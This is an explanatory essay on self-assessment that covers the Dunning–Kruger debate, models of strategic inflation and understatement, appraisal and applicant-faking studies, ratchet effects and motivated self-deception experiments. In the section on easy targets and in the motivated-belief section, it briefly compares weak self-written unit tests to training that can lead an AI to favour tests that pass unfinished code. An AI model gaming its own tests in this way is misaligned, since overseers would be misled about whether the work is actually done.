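Later work mostly points to a small effect. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, recommends methods that allow for nonlinear relationships and concludes in the subtitle that the effect has "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, found the effect in its own data but reads the recent literature as suggesting that it is minimal and confined to people with very low IQ scores. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports that result for both scores and ranks.

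### Do weak performers know which answers are wrong?

The most direct way to test the double burden is to check whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, instead of asking them for one overall guess.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, modeled a rational person judging their own performance. As in Moore and Healy's model, the person combines a prior expectation with imperfect evidence, in this case a sense of whether each answer was right. Either the prior expectation or the imperfect sense of correctness can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

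Imperfect feelings about which answers are right can make weaker performers guess too high and stronger ones too low, even when both are equally good judges. Suppose everyone misjudges one answer in five. Someone with 3 correct answers out of 10 will think, on average, that 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8 are correct, and someone with 9 correct will think that 9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 7.4 are. If the weaker performer instead misjudges two answers in five, their estimate rises to 3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4 = 4.6, and the overestimate doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. The dispute is about whether weaker performers do misjudge their answers more often.

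Jansen's team repeated Kruger and Dunning's logic and grammar studies with more than 3,500 people in each. In the version of the model that best fit the results, weak performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right. Dunning counts this as support for his original theory, and it is probably his best evidence that the effect reflects more than equal noise across skill levels.

The psychologist Robert McIntosh and his colleagues in Edinburgh reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2019 study. They had people point at a dot or remember where it had been, and measured skill on separate trials so that luck couldn't create the effect. The unskilled did have poorer insight, but this contributed little to their overestimates.

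In *Skill and self-knowledge*, they then used a reasoning task. Each of 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual puzzles that measured skill and another 90 that were used for all the other measures. Every puzzle had two possible solutions, and in the second set people rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 4. At the end they estimated their score and rank. The usual pattern appeared, as skill correlated at −0.57 with errors about rank and −0.43 with errors about the score.

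The team measured insight by comparing d′ with meta-d′. The first describes how well a person tells the right solution from the wrong one. The second is calculated from the person's confidence ratings, and is the d′ that would produce those ratings if the person had perfect access to the evidence behind each choice. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ therefore shows how much of what people know is reflected in their confidence ratings.

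Weak performers had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the ratio was unrelated to performance (−0.13, with a margin of error that included zero). Weak performers had less information but used it as well as anyone else did. The team then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between low skill and overestimated rank. The route through performance had a strength of −0.69, while the routes through insight totaled +0.15, so differences in insight slightly reduced the effect.

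The large figure for performance is partly a product of arithmetic, because the error is the self-estimate minus performance. The small positive figure is more informative, because it should have been negative if poor insight inflated people's estimates.

The overall guesses also fit noise plus bias well. People guessed on average that they were at the 58th percentile, and low scorers misjudged their rank by more, as usual. But people underestimated their scores, guessing 62 on average when the true average was 78, and top performers misjudged their scores by more.

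The weak performers rated their confidence in individual puzzle answers at about 2.3 out of 4 on average, well below the best performers. A defender of Kruger and Dunning could argue that this is still overconfident, because people who score barely above chance should be near 1. McIntosh's team answers that the best performers also gave about 2.3 when they got a puzzle wrong, so this may just be the rating people choose when they're unsure. That seems plausible, though it depends on what people mean by a rating of 2.

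The same group's newest test applied this method to scepticism about Covid vaccines, which many people attribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect. During the pandemic, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults a test of basic biology and probability and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. Vaccine sceptics did know less on average, but they were also less confident in their answers, and confidence rose with knowledge across the sample.

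Dunning had cited a different vaccine study, in which about a third of 1,300 Americans claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this third knew the least. McIntosh's team points out that the knowledge test included a question about the discredited link between vaccines and autism, so opponents of vaccination were bound to score lower. This objection undermines the study's conclusions about attitudes to vaccines, but it does less to cast doubt on the finding that some people claim a doctor's knowledge and don't have it.

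### When a wrong rule feels right

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dunning describes an experiment on financial questions, such as how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but people who forget that interest earns interest get £200. They are quite confident because they have followed a clear but incorrect rule. People with no rule are more aware that they don't know. According to Dunning, the effect is strongest when people have this kind of systematic misconception.

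In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh's team also accepts that someone who consistently follows a mistaken rule can be both wrong and very sure, but treats this as a special case. Their puzzles gave people little opportunity to follow such a rule, since a person who couldn't see the pattern mostly had to guess. In Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles, by contrast, one natural misreading produced wrong answers from start to finish, so it isn't surprising that the two teams found different things. None of these experiments measured how common misleading rules are in ordinary life, and that question remains open.

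Dunning's most striking example is a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Thirty-six failed the assessment, but only three of them realised it. After watching a video of themselves, 17 of the 36 did.

Dunning offers this as a measure that avoids regression artifacts. But if almost everyone in the class assumed they had passed, almost everyone who failed would be wrong, like the hospital visitors who all rated themselves 7 out of 10. The video result is harder to dismiss as an artifact. More than half of the students who failed watched their own mistakes and still didn't recognise the failure, as one would expect of people who don't know what good CPR looks like.

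*Unskilled and unaware* (2024) adds another hint, reporting that low performers' confidence in their self-assessments rose with the size of their error. People who knew they were guessing should not show that pattern.

### Which claims survive

Even if regression explains the entire pattern, low scorers still overestimate themselves. Gelman (2021) makes this point in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, although he sympathises with the statistical critics. Dunning says much the same and gives an example where the overestimates could matter. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology course, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. For a patient, it makes no difference whether noise or a lack of self-insight produced that belief. However, some low scorers were unlucky on the day and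 overestimated their score without overestimating their ability.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that low scorers overestimate themselves by *more* than noise and general optimism predict. Those two factors can explain most of the classic graph, and on hard tasks the top performers misjudge their rank the most. The remaining effect is probably small in general, but larger on tasks where a wrong rule feels right.

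Weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and teaching people a skill can correct their view of past work. So the mechanism that Kruger and Dunning proposed exists. But there isn't good evidence that it produces most of the measured overestimation, and the Edinburgh results count against it for ordinary reasoning puzzles.

Both sides treat the error as honest. Dunning holds that people report what they believe and can't see why it's wrong, while his critics hold that people report a vague guess that leans upward. The equation is also consistent with deliberate exaggeration, since m would rise if everyone boasted a little. But low scorers still gave inflated estimates when they were paid for accuracy, which suggests they weren't just boasting.

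Magnus and Peresetsky excluded the clearest strategic self-assessments in this literature from their analysis. They had students' predictions for three exams a year but used only those for the second. Students needed 25 marks on the third exam to pass the course, and many worked out that a prediction close to 25 could earn the bonus point that turned a 24 into a pass.

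## When do people inflate their self-assessments on purpose?

The Moscow students who aimed their predictions at 25 marks had worked out what a prediction could earn them and chose it accordingly. Whether other people do the same should depend on what they gain and lose by reporting something other than what they believe.

### A small model

Suppose each extra point in a report r brings a person a benefit worth a, and departing from their belief b costs them (k/2)(r − b)². The cost covers guilt, the risk of embarrassment and the trouble of keeping a story straight. Because the gap is squared, small exaggerations are nearly free, and doubling an exaggeration makes it four times as costly. The person chooses the r that maximizes

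a × r − (k/2)(r − b)²

Nudging the report up a little more gains a and costs k(r − b) per point. It pays to keep going until the two are equal, so the best report is

r = b + a/k

With a = 2 and k = 0.2, students inflate their scores by 10 points. A student who expects a 50 says 60, which brings a benefit of 20 and a penalty of 10. Saying 70 would bring a benefit of 40 and a penalty of 40, for a net benefit of zero. Ben said 80, which would require an a of 6 with the same k, so he must either want the advanced class about three times as much or mind lying less.

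Now suppose that, with probability q, the teacher compares Ben's report r with his mark p and imposes a penalty of (c/2)(r − p)². Ben expects his mark to be about b, so he expects the penalty to grow with his inflation, and his best inflation becomes a/(k + qc). If q = 0.5 and c = 0.4, his best inflation falls from 10 points to 5.

So inflation should rise with the stakes and fall as checks become more likely or their consequences more severe. It should also be unrelated to skill, because neither p nor b appears in a/k. A weak student and a strong one with the same a and k both add 10 points, unlike in the Dunning–Kruger pattern. There are two exceptions. Someone who expects a 95 out of 100 has room to add only 5. The stakes can also depend on skill. If the pass mark is 50, two extra points are worth more to a student on 48 than to one on 70.

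A teacher who knew a and k could subtract 10 from every report. But then a scrupulous student who expects a 50 and reports 50 would be counted as a 40, which pressures honest people to inflate too. In practice, k varies between people and the teacher can't see it, so no single correction works for everyone.

The squared cost is unrealistic in one respect. It is almost zero for a tiny exaggeration, which implies that everybody inflates a little whenever there is anything to gain. *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers* (Ma, Riener and Xu, 2024) uses a cost that allows for complete honesty. In its model, students rate themselves and their groupmates from 0 to 10, and the cost of a lie of d points is (d + 1)^θ − 1, where θ measures how much the student minds lying. In a group of six, each extra point a student gives herself is worth 5, one for each groupmate she gains on.

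If θ is 1, each point of exaggeration carries a penalty of only 1, so she gives herself the highest score. If θ is 2, the total penalty is 3 for one point, 8 for two and 15 for three, so she exaggerates by one or two points. If θ is 3, even one point carries a penalty of 7, so she tells the truth. The same incentive can therefore lead some people in a classroom to exaggerate as much as possible, others to exaggerate slightly and others to answer honestly.

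### When the self-mark counts

Some universities let students mark themselves, and sometimes those marks count toward the final mark. *Summative self-assessment in higher education* (Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues, 2012) compared two first-year courses taught by the same professor at the University of Cádiz. Just before the final exam, students wrote down the mark out of 10 they thought they should receive. This counted for 5% of the final mark in one course and nothing in the other. In the first course, writing 10 instead of 8 therefore gained a student a tenth of a mark.

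| | Self-mark counted for 5% | Self-mark didn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 60 | 62 |
| Average self-mark | 7.72 | 6.89 |
| Average mark from professor | 7.44 | 6.78 |
| Average gap | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| Correlation between the two marks | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Largest overestimate | +4.1 | +2.3 |
| Largest underestimate | −2.4 | −1.1 |

The average gap was bigger where the self-mark counted, as the model predicts. But neither gap differed significantly from zero, and the difference between them, 0.17 marks, has a margin of error of about 0.43. The correlations are not clearly different either. If the true correlations were equal, samples this small would differ by that much about one time in five. The students were also taking different courses and weren't randomly assigned. These figures are too weak to support Tejeiro and colleagues' conclusion that over- and underestimates "increase dramatically"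 when the mark counts.

Weaker students overrated themselves by more, especially in the course where the self-mark counted (the correlation between mark and gap, ignoring the sign, was 0.71 there and 0.47 in the other course). Regression to the mean would produce this pattern without any strategy, because a low mark almost guarantees a large gap when self-marks barely track the professor's. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that weak students exploited the rule, or that the model's prediction about skill failed.

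The interviews are better evidence of motive. The professor spoke to the ten students with the largest discrepancies, all of them from the course where the self-mark counted. Some who had marked themselves too high said they wanted the best grade they could get, which is fairly believable because it is embarrassing to admit to your professor. Others said that judging their own learning was hard, or that they didn't know why they had done it. Honest and dishonest students alike would say that judging was hard, so that answer is little evidence of motive either way.

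Students who had marked themselves too low mentioned stress and not wanting to look selfish. Andrade (2019), in *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment*, describes the study as finding a rise in overestimation and omits these students. But a student who believes she deserves an 8 and writes 6 because an 8 would look greedy also has a reporting gap.

The 7.72 is perhaps the most surprising figure, because every student in that course could have written 10 without any penalty and most evidently didn't. If the 0.17 is really the effect of the stakes, then a = 0.05 marks per point implies a k of about 0.3, and the same students would add 1.7 points if their self-mark made up half the grade. That is a guess from one uncertain number, but it shows why a 5% weight is a poor test of how much people will inflate their marks.

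Ma and colleagues ran a far larger study with higher stakes for students, covering 2,376 first-years in 415 project groups at a Sino-British university in China. Each student's project mark was scaled by their average rating divided by the highest average in their group. In two of the three years, students had to rate themselves as well as their groupmates.

Purely selfish students would give themselves 10 and everyone else 0. Real students gave themselves about 9.7 to 9.8 on average, while the averages they received from their groupmates ranged from 8.6 to 9.4, depending on the year and their sex. After allowing for sex and exam results, students rated themselves about half a point above their groupmates. But the ratings still reflected exam performance, as students with exam marks 20 points higher received ratings about 0.4 points higher.

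Half a point of favouritism is consistent with mild strategic inflation, but also with honest error, because people see all of their own work and only part of anyone else's. The data can't distinguish between these explanations without a comparison group whose ratings didn't count. The data also can't be used to test the prediction about skill, because nearly everyone was already at the top of the scale.

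In the third year the rules banned self-ratings, so students could improve their own position only by marking down their groupmates. The average rating they gave to others hardly changed from the year before, going from 9.48 to 9.45 among men and from 9.31 to 9.30 among women. Apparently, most of these students were willing to rate themselves generously but not to mark down their groupmates for their own gain.

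### Making each claim specific

How hard it is to lie also depends on what people have to write. Faculty Focus' *How Accurately Do Students Track Their Participation* describes a 2011 experiment in which students in three sections of a course, each with over 50 students, recorded their own contributions to class discussion for 4% of the grade. On a card they handed in at the end of class, they had to write a phrase or sentence about each comment they claimed. On five of the 20 discussion days, graduate students secretly kept their own count.

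The two sets of counts had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95, and the students did not overrate their participation, although earlier studies had found that students do when they grade it themselves. Inventing a comment is a more definite lie than rounding up an impression, and someone who was in the room could contradict it. On days when participation didn't count, students reported fewer comments than they had made, probably because they had no reason to write them all down.

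The wider evidence from education is less informative about intent. *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023) pooled 160 articles covering about 29,000 students who had scored their own work. On average, the students overrated their work by about 0.2 standard deviations. The overestimate was smaller among those who had received feedback, had practised self-assessment or knew the subject better, as we'd expect if much of it is honest error.

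The same analysis found a smaller overestimate when the exercise wasn't meant to help students improve. This counts against Andrade's argument that students judge themselves fairly accurately when self-assessment serves their learning. But the pooled studies used very different methods and often left out important details, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the stakes.

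### Self-appraisal at work

A self-appraisal may affect an employee's raise or promotion. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 128 samples in which workers and their supervisors both rated the workers' performance. In Western samples, the self-ratings averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than the supervisors' ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average employee's self-rating would be at about the 63rd percentile of the supervisors' ratings. The two ratings correlated at only 0.22.

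A supervisor's rating is another person's report, not p itself, and it has its own belief error and possibly its own reporting gap. The comparison therefore adds unknowns to an equation that already had too many, so the 0.32 can't be read as the average amount of deliberate inflation.

There is also direct evidence that many employees don't realise their boss disagrees with their self-assessment. *Self and Superior Assessment* (Fisher and Russ, 1986) reviews a study in which 65% of lower-level supervisors rated their own performance as outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their superiors put only 23% of them in those categories. In another study it cites, employees' guesses about their superior's rating correlated at 0.04 with the actual rating, which is no better than guessing at random. In a third, employees' estimates of their superior's rating fell between their own ratings and the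 superior's actual ratings. Employees who were inflating their ratings on purpose would usually have a better idea of what their superior thinks.

To identify deliberate inflation, researchers have to change the incentive and see whether the ratings change. *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation* (Farh and Werbel, 1985; journal article 1986) reports a field experiment that varied what people thought the self-appraisal was for and whether they expected anyone to check it against an independent measure. Both affected how leniently people rated themselves. In the model, the purpose changes a and the check changes q, but neither gives people new information about how well they had done.

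Other work is consistent with the model's prediction. *Effects of context on the leniency, accuracy, and utility of self-appraisals*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, reports that people rated themselves more leniently and less accurately when a reward depended on the rating than when the rating was only for feedback. It also reports that earlier studies found the same. Fisher and Russ cite a 1982 review by Mabe and West, who found that self-ratings agreed better with other measures when people knew that somebody might compare the two.

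However, a person who expects a check may also think harder before answering, so some of the improvement could come from more accurate beliefs rather than less lying. The same thesis cites evidence that people rate themselves less leniently after seeing how others performed, which could happen even if everyone answered honestly.

*Examining the impact of impression management context and self-monitoring*, another Virginia Tech thesis, tried to measure self-deception and impression management in the same people. Participants built models twice, once with a reward for a good self-appraisal and once without. Inflation without a reward would count as self-deception, and any extra inflation with a reward as impression management. This is close to splitting r − p into belief error and reporting gap, although inflation without a reward could also come from a simple mistake or a wish to look good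 to the experimenter. The results gave only limited support to the prediction that the two would add together.

People don't always rate themselves leniently, either. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports no sign of leniency in a study that reproduced the conditions Mabe and West had identified as favourable to accuracy.

### What job applicants claim

Job applicants have much stronger reasons to exaggerate than students with 5% of a mark at stake, and they are rarely caught on the basis of a single questionnaire. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) pooled studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants rated themselves a little under half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability. The difference was only about 0.1 standard deviations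 on traits such as extraversion and openness, which matter less to most employers.

That selectivity suggests strategy, because people who were simply vain would have no reason to inflate the traits employers care about more than others. But the two groups contain different people, and perhaps conscientious people apply for more jobs. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do Applicants Fake?*, avoided this problem by giving the same people the questionnaire twice, first in a real job application and later with a request to answer honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher when the job was at stake. So a large minority inflated their answers and many people didn't, which fits the idea that some people mind lying more than others.

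Another way to catch exaggeration is to ask people about experience they can't have. In *Inflation Bias in Self-Assessment Examinations*, Anderson, Warner and Spencer (1984) asked applicants for state government jobs to rate their experience with a list of tasks. Some tasks, such as "matrixing solvency files", didn't exist, but nearly half the applicants claimed experience with at least one. A few may have misread the question or assumed the task was jargon for something they had done, so some of these claims may not have been lies. Claiming experience with a fake task is still much better evidence of exaggeration than a high rating for a real skill, which might be accurate.

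In *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, Levashina and colleagues (2009) used made-up items like these to study how mental ability relates to faking. They found that applicants with higher mental ability were less likely to fake, but exaggerated more when they did. The model can account for this only if a or k depends on ability, which is plausible. An able applicant has a better chance of getting the job honestly, and may also be better at judging what will go unnoticed.

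### Claiming less than you can do

People sometimes gain by making themselves look worse. Suppose Farah runs a sales office and expects to sell 100 machines next year. Head office asks her to propose a target and will pay her a bonus if she meets it. Each machine she takes off the target makes her more likely to earn the bonus, so *a* is now the benefit per point of understatement, and the best report is *r* = *b* − *a*/*k*. With the same numbers as before, she proposes 90.

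Her understatement is hard to detect. Everyone would see the shortfall if she promised 110 and sold 100, but if she promises 90 and sells 100, she looks successful. If she slows down in December and stops at 92, head office may never learn what she could have sold. Understatement is therefore usually less likely to be exposed than overstatement, and the model predicts more of it when the stakes are the same.

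The economist Michael Jensen (2003) argued in *Paying People to Lie* that companies cause this behaviour by tying bonuses to budget targets. Managers know the target will determine their pay, so they ask for an easy one. Their superiors expect this and push the number up, so both sides negotiate with figures they don't believe.

Managers keep gaming the system after the target is set. A manager who is slightly short of the target near the end of the year rushes sales through, perhaps at a discount. A manager who has already earned the maximum bonus, or has no hope of earning any, holds sales back for next year. Jensen thought the worst damage was to information, because the company plans its production and spending with numbers that its own pay scheme has distorted. He wanted firms to keep budgets but stop tying bonuses to them. Other schemes keep the target but pay managers most when they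 set it honestly. Jensen's case rests mostly on reasoning and examples, and doesn't show how much a typical manager hides.

Targets also give people a reason to hold back when this year's result sets next year's target. Say Farah's target is 90 and she sells 100. Head office concludes that 100 is possible and makes it the new target, so she has to work as hard as she can every year for the same bonus, and loses it if one big customer leaves. If she stops at 91, next year's target stays easy to meet. Economists call this the *ratchet effect* because the target moves up easily and rarely comes back down. They studied it in Soviet factories, where managers avoided beating the plan by too much for the same reason.

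The sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a US machine shop in the 1940s and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece, but on well-paid jobs the men stopped once they had earned about $1.25 an hour because they expected management to cut the rate if anyone earned much more. Nobody asked them for a self-assessment, but their output served as one, and they kept it below what they knew they could do.

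### Easy targets and easy tests

Farah set a low target, so she can truthfully say "I met my target". A person who sets their own target can look better than they are without making a false claim about the result.

Suppose Ben, who expects a 50, has a teacher who thinks of a pass as 80. Ben could say that he will get an 80. Or, if the teacher lets him write his own exam, he could write one that anybody at his level would pass, and then truthfully report that he passed. Either way, a teacher who assumes the exam was a normal one will overrate him by 30 points.

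A unit test works like a target for code. Suppose the sales-tax function from earlier should charge 20% on most goods and nothing on children's clothes, but the programmer forgot the exemption. A test that checks only whether an ordinary item costing 100 comes to 120 will pass. If the programmer wrote that test, "all tests pass" is as true as Farah's claim, and just as useful to the programmer, because it makes unfinished work look finished.

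An easy standard doesn't prove intent in either case. Farah might have proposed 90 because she doubted she could sell 100, and the programmer might not have known about the exemption. Head office can compare Farah's 90 with last year's sales, but a message that 225 tests passed comes with no such baseline. To find out how hard the tests were, somebody has to read them or run them on code with known faults.

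## Can incentives change what people sincerely believe about themselves?

When Ben told his teacher to expect an 80, he knew he had probably scored 50. Suppose instead that after hearing about the advanced class, he dwells on the exam questions that went well and comes to expect an 80, so he is sincere when he tells his teacher to expect one.

This Ben and Ana both have a belief error of 30 and a reporting gap of zero. But Ana misread some questions and would expect an 80 whether or not there was a class to get into. Ben would have expected a 50 without the class, so his 80 is a *motivated belief*.

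Separating him from Ana takes one more number. Let b₀ be what a person would have believed with nothing to gain. The overstatement then has three parts:

r − p = (b₀ − p) + (b − b₀) + (r − b)

The first part is ordinary misjudgement, which accounts for all of Ana's 30 points. The second is the incentive's effect on belief, which accounts for the new Ben's, and the third is the reporting gap, which accounts for the old Ben's. The second part doesn't require a decision to mislead anyone, just as training can favour weak tests in an AI that has no plan to cheat.

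Nobody can observe b₀ in a person who has something to gain, but researchers can estimate its average by giving a random half of a group the incentive and comparing what the two halves believe.

### Why would anyone deceive themselves?

Believing something false about yourself is usually costly. Ben might stop revising, or join a class he can't follow. But von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that the benefits can be larger than the costs because self-deception helps people deceive others. Their argument goes roughly like this:

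1. People can gain by deceiving others, for example about how able they are.
2. Other people lose by it, so they look out for signs of lying. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story, and the strain may show.
3. Someone who believes the false story has no second version to keep track of and no intent to hide. If the truth comes out, others may also punish an honest mistake less than a lie.
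4. A tendency to self-deception can therefore help people deceive others, and evolution could favour it wherever that help was worth more than an accurate belief.

They add that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they should, which brings social advantages even when they aren't trying to hide a particular lie.

The second step is probably the weakest. In experiments, people judging whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If listeners are that easy to fool, Ben gains little by fooling himself first. Defenders reply that most of these experiments involve strangers telling lies with little at stake, and that a spouse or an experienced recruiter may do better.

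In one of the replies the journal printed alongside the article, David Dunning questioned the third step. He suggested that people can also deceive well by not caring about the truth. An applicant who says whatever sounds good, without asking whether it's true, also has no strain to hide, and may have no definite b at all.

Steven Pinker objected that a wrong belief counts as self-deception only if the person also has an accurate version stored somewhere. Van Leeuwen, in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, finds a similar fault in Trivers's earlier definition, "active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind", which could describe someone who is simply mistaken. Von Hippel and Trivers's answer is that the mind is divided enough for a person to remember something unconsciously while consciously believing the opposite. If they're right, b in the equation has to mean the conscious belief,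 since that is the one a person compares with what they say.

Van Leeuwen also doubts the fourth step, because he thinks self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. The psychologist Hugo Mercier made a similar case in his reply to the article. Experiments on living people can't really settle this, because a by-product may also be useful. They can show whether having a reason to persuade others raises sincere confidence, but in 2011 there was little direct evidence either way.

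### Fifteen euros for being convincing

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in an experiment published in 2019, which they also describe in a 2020 blog post, *persuasion and self persuasion*. In a Munich laboratory, 288 people spent ten minutes on 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The computer put them in groups of four. After the test, half of them learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about this. Since the test was already over, the news couldn't affect anyone's score.

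Everyone then privately stated how likely they were to be among the top two in their group. To reward honest answers, the researchers asked what chance of winning would make a €3 lottery as attractive as a bet that paid €3 if they were in the top two. The computer drew the lottery's chance of winning at random and gave each person whichever option their answer implied they preferred. Under this rule, people have the best chance of winning if they state what they believe.

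Two of the four people in each group are in the top two, so the true average is 50%, and part of the three-part equation can be filled in. A follow-up experiment with 400 people repeated this stage.

| | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average belief with nothing to gain | 57.8 | 54.4 |
| Average belief with a chance to earn by persuading | 62.0 | 60.8 |
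| Ordinary overestimate (b₀ − p) | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Push from the incentive (b − b₀) | 4.2 | 6.4 |

The incentive accounts for about a third of the overestimate among would-be persuaders in the main experiment and more than half in the follow-up. The first result is fragile because the difference is no longer statistically significant without one person in the comparison group, who gave themselves a 5% chance of being in the top two and was in fact not. The results from the follow-up and from pooling both experiments are clearer.

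The payment rule gave people less reason to report their true beliefs than it might seem. Knowingly overstating a belief by a fraction d lowers the chance of winning by only d²/2. For an overstatement of 4.2 points and a prize of €3, the expected loss is about a quarter of a cent, which would deter hardly anyone. The confidentiality of the answers is stronger evidence that people believed the numbers they reported, because they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. They might still have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter, but Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for that in the follow-up and found no sign of it.

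The next stage tested whether confidence helped contestants earn money. The people who had heard nothing about the €15 now played employers, and each interviewed four contestants for a few seconds. Each contestant said one sentence, stating the percentage chance that they had been in the top two. Employers earned money for judging correctly, and contestants earned money for being among the two rated highest.

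Confident people may be persuasive for other reasons, such as charm, so the researchers needed to vary confidence at random. Before the interviews, they showed each contestant a coloured ball. For contestants in the top two, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for everyone else the numbers were reversed. Each contestant therefore had a one-in-four chance of seeing a misleading colour, and luck alone made some more or less confident than others who had performed equally well.

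Each extra percentage point of confidence that came from this luck raised the employer's rating by 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57. Controlling for the percentage that the contestant said aloud reduced this only to 0.29, so the employers were probably also reacting to something in the face or voice. That fits the idea that real confidence is hard to fake. But the gain is small, since the 4.2 points of extra confidence from the first stage would raise the rating by only about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

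In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars. In those sessions, confidence didn't seem to help the contestants, and employers were better at identifying those who had done well. If that held up, it would suggest that self-deception protects people less against trained listeners, the opposite of what von Hippel and Trivers would expect. However, very few contestants in these sessions happened to get a misleading ball, so the results can't separate confidence from ability.

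### Talking yourself into it

Persuading others could change a person's beliefs even without self-deception. *Persuasion and self persuasion* also discusses a theory by Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning is shaped by the need to find arguments that convince other people. On this account, a person who has just collected five reasons why the exam went well may come to believe it, because those are the reasons now in mind.

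In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave people 30 general-knowledge questions, with 15 seconds for each. Half of the participants then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards were paid to estimate their own score and rank accurately. The other half did these tasks in the opposite order, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Those who wrote the essay first were more confident in their estimates, although the two groups had performed about equally well. Since they were paid for accuracy, this suggests they were not just bluffing. The more confident people were also more persuasive.

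This design can't show which theory is right, because the first group had already written the essay when they gave their estimates. The Munich experiment is more informative because it measured beliefs before anyone had tried to persuade others, although contestants may already have been rehearsing in their heads.

Soldà and colleagues also examined how the belief might form, which the Munich experiment did not. They let some participants pick ten of the 30 questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. People who had to be persuasive picked questions in a way that gave them more favorable feedback.

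Suppose someone got 18 of the 30 questions right. She checks the ten she felt surest about, finds nine correct, and concludes that she got about 27 right overall. All the feedback was true, and she never decided to believe anything false, but she treated ten hand-picked questions as a fair sample.

Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) argued that overconfidence has a broader benefit in helping people gain status, because others take confidence as a sign of competence. In their experiments, overconfident people reached a higher standing in groups, and people prompted to want status rated themselves higher on skills that bring status in business. Those self-ratings are weaker evidence of belief than the private bets in Munich.

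Soldà and colleagues cite a field study that followed 894 high-school boys over two school years. Boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular over time. According to Scientific American, overrating their intelligence may not have helped, perhaps because teenage boys cared less about intelligence. So the status account shouldn't be taken to mean that every inflated belief helps. The study also can't rule out that something else, such as being outgoing, made the same boys both overconfident and popular.

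### Convenient mistakes

People sometimes misunderstand a problem in a way that benefits them. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) studied this with three sets of experiments involving thousands of participants. If people get a problem wrong only because it's hard, they should get it wrong about as often when the mistake hurts them as when it helps. If they make the mistake mainly when it helps them justify a selfish choice, that suggests they could have avoided it.

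Exley and Kessler found such errors in a simple task that left little room for confusion, and in more complicated ones that produce two well-known biases. One is *correlation neglect*, which means counting the same evidence twice. If a friend praises Ana's essay and a second friend just repeats the first, Ana has heard only one independent opinion. The other is *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first number one sees.

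Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reran the original code and reproduced every result. They couldn't fully check how robust the findings were because some data on individual participants were missing.

It's harder to say whether these people were sincerely confused. Some may have stopped thinking once they reached an answer they liked, which would be motivated belief. Others may have seen the right answer and chosen the selfish option anyway, knowing it would pass for an honest mistake. Exley and Kessler write that people may "appeal to such confusion" to justify what they do, which fits both explanations. This makes it harder to excuse a bad self-assessment on the grounds that the task was confusing, since the confusion may depend on what the person stood to gain.

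The same bias can affect how people see themselves. Bolte and Fan gave people related pieces of news about their own score on an IQ test and found that they tended to overlook the connection when the news was good. This asymmetry disappeared when the news was about something that didn't affect their self-image. But the asymmetry was too small to make people's overall beliefs about their scores respond noticeably more to good news than to bad.

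### Can a questionnaire find self-deception?

Psychologists have tried to measure sincere and deliberate inflation separately since at least 1984, when Delroy Paulhus proposed two kinds of flattering self-description. *Self-deceptive enhancement* is an overly positive self-description that the person believes, while *impression management* is deliberately tailoring a self-description to an audience. The first is a form of belief error, and the second contributes to the reporting gap.

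Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 statements measuring self-deception and 20 measuring impression management. The self-deception statements are mostly about competence and good judgement, such as never regretting one's decisions. The impression management statements are about virtue, such as never swearing or dropping litter. People rate how true each statement is from 1 to 7, and the usual scoring counts only the most extreme answers, on the assumption that hardly anyone could give them truthfully.

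Some evidence supports separating self-deception from impression management. Answers to the two sets of statements form separate clusters, and impression management scores rise more than self-deception scores when people answer publicly instead of anonymously. But the scales are much worse at showing which of the two an individual is doing. When Cornelia Pauls and Nicolas Crost (2004) asked people to fake their answers, self-deception scores also changed, which shouldn't happen if that scale measured only sincere beliefs.

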